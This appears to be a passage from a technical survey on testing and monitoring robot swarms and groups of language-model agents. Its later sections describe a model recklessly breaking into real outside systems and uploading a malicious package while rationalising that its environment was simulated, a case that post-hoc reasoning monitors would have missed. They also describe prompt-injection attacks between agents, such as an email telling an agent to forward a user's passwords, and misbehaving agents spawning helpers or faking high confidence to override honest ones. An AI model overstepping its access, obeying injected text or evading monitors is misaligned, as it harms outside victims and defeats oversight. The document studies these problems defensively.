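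Some of these requirements would be much easier to test than others. If collisions occur independently, about three days without one would support a rate below one a day at 95 percent confidence. But if the 0.1 percent is a relative increase, measuring it would take roughly a million collisions, or more than 2,700 years of operation at one collision a day. A designer would have to set a larger margin or support the requirement with something other than collision counts.

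The example requirements also cover broken wheels and lost communication, but not robots that send false messages. One requirement depends on true messages, because it lets the swarm operate only where people carry devices that tell the robots their location. Abeywickrama and colleagues checked every requirement in simulation except this one. They also leave a worked example of the full process to future work, so the cloakroom example illustrates the stages but doesn't show that following them makes a swarm safe.

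### One task in a model, two simulators and a real arena

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested part of the cloakroom task at several levels of realism. Five robots searched a 3.7-by-3.7-meter area for three carriers and took them to a delivery zone. The robots were supposed to stay out of a red zone in front of the fire exit and enter an amber buffer around it only one at a time.

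The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one with realistic physics, and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built formal models from the simulation data and analyzed them with a model checker.

All the levels agreed that the swarm broke the fire exit rule, but they disagreed considerably on how badly:

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
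|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

In the model built from the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone for only 14 of the 200 seconds. Each step toward reality therefore made the result worse. More than one robot was in the amber zone for four times as long in reality as in the simulation. This was the simulation's largest error, and it affected the measure that depends most on how robots interact. With only five real trials, some of these differences may be due to chance. The tracking cameras also lost track of robots at times, once for almost 23 seconds.

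Agreement between the formal models, the simulations and the real robots is strong evidence here because they agree on a failure. If the real swarm had kept the fire exit clear in all five trials, the result would have shown only that the failure rate was likely below about 45 percent. The formal models are also not an independent check on the simulations, because the team built them from averaged simulation data. Even an exhaustive search by a model checker can miss behavior that never occurred in the simulations.

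*Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) proposes making simulated robots less capable than the real ones in every respect, rather than as realistic as possible. If the simulated robots can do the task, the real ones have a better chance of doing it too.

As a next step, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose marking the fire exit with a Bluetooth beacon that robots avoid. This could fix the violation, but keeping the exit clear would then depend on a radio signal that can fail or be forged, so the tests would also have to cover those cases.

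### Monitoring the group while it works

Testing before deployment can't cover everything, so a swarm may also need to check its own behavior as it works, which is called runtime monitoring. Since no single robot can observe the whole group, the robots have to combine their observations.

Yan and Julius (2020), in *Distributed Monitoring of Robot Swarms with Swarm Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a swarm by averages over all its robots, such as its center or spread. Each robot keeps an estimate of the average. Robots communicate in pairs, replace both estimates with their midpoint, and adjust for changes in their own positions. Yan and Julius derive a limit on the expected error, which lets a robot calculate how confident it can be that the swarm meets a requirement. For example, a swarm carrying supplies could drop them only if its center has reached the right area within three seconds.

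The method assumes a fixed communication network that every robot knows. If the network breaks, the monitor can miss exactly the failure it should detect. Suppose ten robots start together at position 0 and lose contact between two groups of five. One group drives 50 meters left and the other 50 meters right. The average position is still 0 and the average squared position is 2,500, so the true variance, a measure of spread, is

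2,500 − 0² = 2,500

But the robots on the left exchange estimates only with each other. They arrive at an average position of −50 and an average squared position of 2,500, which gives

2,500 − (−50)² = 0

The robots on the left conclude that the whole swarm is in one place, and so do the robots on the right. A robot could avoid this mistake by also checking when it last received fresh information from each member.

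False reports cause trouble even if the network keeps working. If one of ten robots misstates its position by 100 meters, the estimated center moves by 10 meters. A robot that keeps sending the same estimate without updating it can pull the others toward that value, as the fourth drone did with its altitude.

A monitor may also detect a problem too late to prevent harm. In *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024), each monitor can decide only whether a property held at a past moment for which it already has enough information. That delay is acceptable for detecting a stalled search, but not for preventing a collision.

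Robots can also monitor their neighbors for faults. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) lists several approaches, such as comparing a robot's behavior with a simulation of it or combining observations from several neighbors. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), a robot compares data from its usual source with data from a backup path. This method works only if the backup data is correct. But detecting faulty individuals would not have been enough in Yao and colleagues' simulations, because the misled drone's error looked like normal noise and the drone that crashed had no fault.

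### What a passed test supports

Passing a test made up of random, independent runs supports an upper limit on the failure rate for that mix of scenarios. Passing a directed search shows only that the search found no failure in the time allowed, because no general formula converts 24 hours of unsuccessful searching into a probability of failure.

The proof for W-MSR establishes that honest robots' values stay in range whatever the misbehaving robots send, which no number of test runs could do. But a proof can be based on the designers' mistaken assumptions. The developers of Adaptive Swarm believed that the leader would always fly ahead of its followers, and a proof that assumed this could have been valid without applying to the follower that hit the wall.

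It therefore makes sense to run a directed search before attempting a proof, because finding a counterexample may save months of work. After the proof, engineers can test whether its assumptions hold on real robots, but these tests also have limits. For instance, the safety margin for collision avoidance assumed that reported gaps are never off by more than 0.5 meters. If 1,000 independent measurements all stay within that limit, they suggest that larger errors occur in fewer than 0.3 percent of measurements. At ten measurements a second, that would still allow a larger error every 33 seconds on average. If an attacker can choose the error, the measurements provide no support for the assumption.

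## Groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that lets a text-generating model such as GPT or Claude act, for example by running code, searching files or sending email. Several agents can share a job by writing messages to each other. Like a robot in a swarm, each agent often acts on information it can't check, so researchers have begun to apply the results on Byzantine robots to these groups.

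Those results rest on premises that suit robots sending numbers better than models sending text:

| Premise | In a robot swarm | With language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed update rule | An honest robot averages the values left after trimming | The model writes each reply afresh, and no short rule describes how |
| Ordered values | 10 meters is less than 12 | Two plans or two diagnoses have no order |
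| Independent faults | Plausible if the robots' hardware differs | Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions |
| Countable members | One robot, one key | An agent may start new agents during a task |
| A known F | The designer estimates it before the mission | One message can turn an honest agent into a misbehaving one |

### Agreement without a fixed rule

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a number. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one result over another. In every round, each agent saw all the others' proposals and short justifications, made a new proposal, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Consensus counted as valid if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started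 with it.

If no agent misbehaves, ordinary code can reach consensus in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. The language models reached valid consensus in only 41.6 percent of 600 runs without misbehaving agents. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 percent of runs, and groups of 16 in 33.3 percent. Although no agents were malicious, a warning in the prompt that some might be lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

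Most failures were stalls in which the group ran out of rounds. This was also true when Berdoz and colleagues added one to four misbehaving agents to eight honest ones. The groups succeeded even less often, but they rarely settled on an invalid number. The stopping rule partly explains this. If four misbehaving agents never vote to stop, the group of 12 can stop only if all eight honest agents vote to. The misbehaving agents followed a single strategy and sent everyone the same message, so a more inventive attacker might also have caused more wrong decisions.

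### Trimming before the model reads

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) played a similar game with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an even smaller model. Some misbehaving agents proposed high numbers and others low ones, to keep the honest agents from settling on one value. When every agent hears every other, the 3F + 1 limit allows up to seven misbehaving agents alongside 15 honest ones, but the honest agents often failed to agree when there were only two. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a working algorithm exists but not that a prompted model will find it.

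The remedy was to remove the highest and lowest proposals before the model saw them, one pair for each misbehaving agent. Over ten trials per setting, the honest agents reached agreement this often:

| Temperature (randomness of the model's replies) | None misbehaving | Two misbehaving, untrimmed | Two, trimmed | Four misbehaving, untrimmed | Four, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
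| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 74 percent, but the main experiment used 30 trials per setting and also found nearly 100 percent. Trimming raised agreement from 60 to 100 percent even when Anand and Pappas set it for six misbehaving agents and there were none. This is probably because trimming leaves all the agents with nearly the same few numbers from the middle of the list, so they have little to disagree about. Trimming added little on a sparser network where the agents already did well.

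Trimming also kept working beyond its theoretical limit, because the misbehaving agents always proposed extreme numbers and had no information about the trimming. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade trimming by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

Only part of W-MSR's guarantee holds for language-model agents. If the designer has not underestimated the number of misbehaving agents, every number left after trimming lies within the range of the honest agents' values, but the model may still reply with a number outside that range. A few lines of code could reject any reply outside the range of the trimmed list, and the proof that honest values stay in range would then apply again. The proof of agreement would still not apply, because it requires each agent to give some minimum weight to every value it keeps.

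All three models in these experiments are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Since success rose so steeply from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B, a leading model would probably win the game almost every time when no agent misbehaves. How well it would do against equally capable misbehaving agents is much less clear, and neither team tested this.

### Answers that cannot be sorted

Trimming requires values that can be ranked from lowest to highest, and most messages between language-model agents can't be ranked this way. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, address this by attaching a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. An agent adopts a neighbor's answer if that answer has a higher confidence than the agent's own, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence.

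Zheng and colleagues report that this method works with six of seven agents Byzantine, although the classical limit is two. On a fully connected network, accuracy rose from 14 percent, or one agent in seven, to 100 percent. But each test used only ten questions, which they chose because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones wrong. The result also relied on a confidence score computed from the models' internal activity, which a designer can't obtain from an agent that an attacker runs. When the agents stated their confidence instead, accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent on mathematics, and from 26 to 30 percent on judging whether requests are safe.

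The classical limit applies to agents that can send any message, including a false confidence. If the group accepts the answer with the highest claimed confidence, one agent that always claims 1.0 overrides any number of honest agents that report 0.9.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested that attack. In their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, agents ignore what others claim about their own reliability:

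1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It receives its neighbors' answers and scores those too.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer.
4. It writes a new answer based on its own and the ones it kept, and the process repeats.

This is W-MSR with quality in place of altitude. It trims only at the bottom, since an answer can't be too good. The tests used seven agents and six rounds, and *F* was 3. In most of them, four agents ran a strong model, two ran a weak one, and one sent wrong answers with a stated confidence of 1.0. In the last row of the table, three agents did so and there were no weak ones. The results are for networks where every agent hears every other:

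| Test | Strong / weak model | Strong agents' accuracy before exchanging answers | Honest majority after confidence weighting | Honest majority after Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini / GPT-3.5-turbo | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 / GPT-4o | 83–85% | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B / Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% | 47% | 75% |
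| Five commonsense benchmarks | Qwen3-4B / Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 38% | 56% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking / Qwen3-4B | 74–78% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.6-sol / none | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The last row is the most informative because GPT-5.6-sol is by far the strongest model in any of these experiments. On its own, it solved every problem. After exchanging answers with three misbehaving agents under confidence weighting, the honest majority was right on only a tenth of them. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of that damage, but the group still did slightly worse than a single agent working alone. The method also used 91 model calls per question, 13 for each agent.

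The method depends on the agents' ability to recognize a good answer. Lee and colleagues prove that if the network is (F+1)-robust and the bound F holds, every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. An answer that meets this standard can still be wrong, and an overconfident agent can discard correct answers. The wrong answers in these tests came from weak models rather than from an attacker trying to write something convincing.

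### Agreement on meaning

Two agents can give the same verdict for incompatible reasons. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to certify that a group agrees on its reasoning as well as its verdict. Their system turns each agent's text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. It then looks for at least 2*f* + 1 agents with the same verdict whose vectors lie within about 37 degrees of a central one, where *f* is the number of Byzantine agents the system tolerates.

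The honest agents' texts differed more from each other than the attacks did from them. A tenth of the honest texts were more than 57 degrees from the honest center. The attacks, which kept the right verdict but corrupted the reasoning, were typically 33 to 49 degrees from it, and 90 percent of the most evasive ones fell within the permitted angle. A drone's false report of 12 meters similarly fits among honest reports of 10 to 12 meters, but here the honest range is so wide that almost any false text fits inside it.

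A stricter output format helped much more than a better filter. When agents had to write in a tighter format, the differences between honest texts shrank by a factor of 20, while the attacks stayed as far from the honest texts as before. A simple comparison of wording also worked better than a comparison of meaning. With 5 percent of honest texts wrongly flagged, comparing wording caught 38 to 80 percent of the attacks, while comparing meaning caught at most 8 percent.

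Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in their own protocol. Suppose five honest agents judge the evidence for a claim insufficient, three honest agents support the claim, and two Byzantine agents vote with the three, creating a five-to-five tie. The published tie-break rule favored support, so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict with valid signatures. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed the flaw. They prove that, even with this fix, certifying the reasoning doesn't let a group reach more decisions than an ordinary certified majority vote with the same guarantees.

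### Copies that make the same mistake

A group can also fail when every agent is honest and nobody attacks it. Ten copies of one model can share the same flaw, like ten drones with the same faulty altimeter, so the earlier calculation for a shared cause of failure applies to them. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is roughly

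k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 votes, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation would bring it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when the nine agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

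If every model in a group answers wrongly, no voting rule that picks one of their answers can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens across 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8 percent accuracy. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models had put the joint failure rate at only 2.3 percent. Some of the 17 may be grading errors, since Chen had already replaced one grader that mis-scored wordy models.

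Language models that get the same question wrong also tend to give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem when models estimate quantities. Pooling 15 small models would have cut their bias by a factor of 3.87 if their errors had been independent, but it did not reduce the bias on one set of questions.

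Trimming can then make the group's estimate worse. Suppose nine agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 70. Seven are copies of one model and estimate 40, while the other two estimate 70. With F = 2, each of the seven discards both correct values as outliers, and the whole group settles at 40. All the assumptions about misbehavior hold, and 40 is within the range of the honest starting values.

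Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why mixing model families achieves so little. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent of false claims. That was the average correlation measured within model families, using one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. At ρ = 0.26, the average across families, both accept 8.2 percent. Halving each checker's error rate while keeping ρ at 0.36 lowers the figure to 4.2 percent, so accuracy matters more here than using different model families. In measurements on 15 open models, pairing across families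 lowered the rate from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, but slightly raised it when verdicts were read with another method.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate. More accurate models make fewer mistakes overall, but a second model becomes less useful for catching the rest.

### When a message acts as an instruction

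The false report of 100 meters could only change a number in an honest drone's average; it could not make the drone stop averaging. A language-model agent receives its instructions and its messages as the same kind of input, so a message can change what the agent does as well as what it concludes. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) gives the example of an email that tells an inbox agent to ignore its instructions and forward the user's saved passwords. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first for language-model applications.

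The proofs for robot swarms assume that at most F members misbehave. Those members may send anything, but an honest robot is assumed to stay honest whatever it receives. That assumption can fail for language-model agents, because a message can bring an honest agent under an attacker's control. This is a more serious problem than a poor estimate of F. If each compromised agent can take over one more per round, a single one becomes eight after three rounds, and the number soon exceeds any F chosen in advance.

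Signatures help more against injected instructions than against false measurements. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a six-agent system in which each message carried a signature and a record of its source agent, task and contributors. This cut the success rate of injections between agents from 31 percent to 2.8 percent. Ordinary code can verify such a record, whereas a model reading the text can't reliably tell an injected instruction from another agent's legitimate request. Still, if each attempt independently has a 2.8 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

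Signatures also don't prevent honest agents from passing on harmful text. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of groups of language-model agents, describes attacks in which honest specialist agents relay outside content until it reaches an agent with access to a powerful tool. *SafeFlow* (2026) counters such attacks by marking everything derived from an untrusted source, tracking the mark through messages and delegated tasks, and holding back consequential actions until it has checked where their inputs came from.

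### False text that outlasts its sender

A false claim can spread through a group even if it contains no instruction. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of a story in which characters move an object several times. Together, the agents knew enough to work out where it ended up. They discussed the case for three rounds, and in half the runs, one of the two witnesses to the last move gave false testimony. The agents ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5, with little or no extended reasoning.

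With honest witnesses, most of the other four agents reached the right answer in 72.5 percent of runs. With one false witness, this fell to 14.2 percent. Grok-4.5 did best with honest witnesses and worst with a false one, so skill at pooling honest evidence didn't protect against false evidence. The remaining three agents mentioned both witnesses about equally often, but 70.7 percent of their statements endorsed the false witness's account and 25.4 percent endorsed the honest one's.

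Some of these failures may be unavoidable. In a third of the stories, the false witness invented an extra move at the end, which the others may have had no way to disprove. If so, "unknown" would have been a sensible answer. About half the failures with a false witness ended without agreement on any location, and the other half ended with a majority for the false location.

In a test with GPT-5.5, removing the false witness after it had testified didn't help much. The group could usually find the truth without the witness's testimony, and did so in 93 of 120 runs when the witness left without testifying. When the witness gave false testimony and then left, the group found the truth in only 37. The averaging drones likewise stayed near 100 meters after the fourth drone fell silent. Blocking a misbehaving agent therefore isn't enough if its claims remain in the conversation. *Auditable Belief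 Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents may also store such claims in shared memory and later retrieve them as facts.

Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen nothing. When they joined the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90 percent, but the group didn't find the correct location any more often. The observers mostly turned wrong answers into undecided ones, which helps if a person can step in but is of little use if the group has to act at once.

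Network design may matter less for groups of language-model agents than it does for W-MSR. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated up to 10,000 agents and found that algebraic connectivity did not explain the outcomes. With four of the eight models tested, populations confidently adopted false claims.

Testing for this requires a definition of failure. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) proposes defining false consensus as adoption of an error that stays above a set threshold across the group for a set number of rounds. Like the recovery bound for flocks, this definition distinguishes a passing mistake from a persistent one.

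### Counting the members

Radio fingerprints tied each name to a physical transmitter, but software agents have no equivalent physical identifier. Many systems also let an agent start helpers as needed. Yang and colleagues point out that the share of malicious members can then change during a task, so a guarantee based on that share is incomplete unless the system also specifies who may join and what new agents inherit.

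A group of ten language-model agents can tolerate three Byzantine members under the 3F + 1 limit. If its only misbehaving agent starts five helpers that share its false instructions, six of the 15 members misbehave, but a group of 15 can tolerate only four. This can happen without an outsider forging an identity, and every helper may hold a valid key. The group could avoid the problem by giving each agent and its helpers one shared vote.

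### Robots run by foundation models

Some robots now use foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to interpret scenes, plan tasks or even produce motor commands. According to *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ordinary content can then direct a robot's physical actions. An attacker may be able to change the robot's plan through a sign on a wall, a retrieved document or another robot's message, without breaking into a motor controller. The survey covers 58 attacks and 61 defenses, and finds that trust between robots is comparatively underexplored.

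The motion safety filters described earlier are still useful here, since a filter with its own reliable position measurements can keep two robots apart even if a forged message has corrupted both planners. A filter also runs fast enough to prevent collisions, whereas 91 model calls per decision would be far too slow. But it enforces only the limits someone has specified, so a filter that only keeps robots at a safe distance would not stop a hospital robot from taking medicine to the wrong patient because of a false message.

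### Is it true that no single agent is misaligned?

A swarm can do harm while every robot follows its program. Similarly, in some AI incidents no single agent is misaligned and the fault lies in the system. Yang and colleagues describe harmless fragments of text that become harmful in combination, and truthful reports that steer a group toward a false belief. But someone has to check this explanation in each case, because a recent set of incidents shows that it can easily seem right at first and be wrong.

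In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In its first account, in July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models believed they were attacking simulated targets. On that reading, Claude resembled the honest drone with a spoofed satellite receiver.

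By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment and judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

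To tell whether harmful behavior comes from a false message or a misaligned agent, testers can correct the message and see whether the behavior changes, or give different agents the same false message. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. All three had the same false premise, so it can't explain the difference.

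The other models behaved differently from Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realized its mistake, although it usually continued when researchers reran it. Every incident involved an instance working alone, so the incidents are not evidence about groups. But they show that false information and a misaligned agent can be present together, and that finding false information doesn't rule out misalignment.

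Language models also don't follow a short program that their behavior can be checked against. An engineer can check whether a drone averaged correctly, but judging whether Claude had weighed the evidence fairly took reruns, edited transcripts and analysis of the model's internal activity. In this case, a company was assessing its own models, and METR, an independent evaluation group, has also agreed to investigate the incidents.

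### What to build into a deployment

The findings on false testimony support recording where each claim came from. If four agents repeat what one witness said, the software should count one source, not five. For this reason, Yan and colleagues recommend separating first-hand evidence from relayed evidence. With the same record, an operator can remove a false claim from shared memory along with anything other agents derived from it, which blocking the sender doesn't do.

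Checks should rely on something other than the text under review. Running the code or querying the original database is better than asking another model whether the answer looks right. If a second model is the only option, it should be chosen for its accuracy rather than for having a different manufacturer, and it should be given the original evidence without the first model's reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

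Another easy test is to ask models about a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, a tester can tell that they share an error without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The test misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low rate does not show that shared errors are rare.

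Restricting the actions a message can trigger is the best-grounded defense because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* proposes giving each agent only the tools its role requires, so that an agent that searches documents can't run code. A designer can also use ordinary code for numerical agreement, cap the number of helpers an agent may start, and require a person's approval for payments or deletions. These limits slow the work, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. The limits also work only if the agent can't bypass them. Mythos 5, for example, reached a security company's database with credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that had installed its package.
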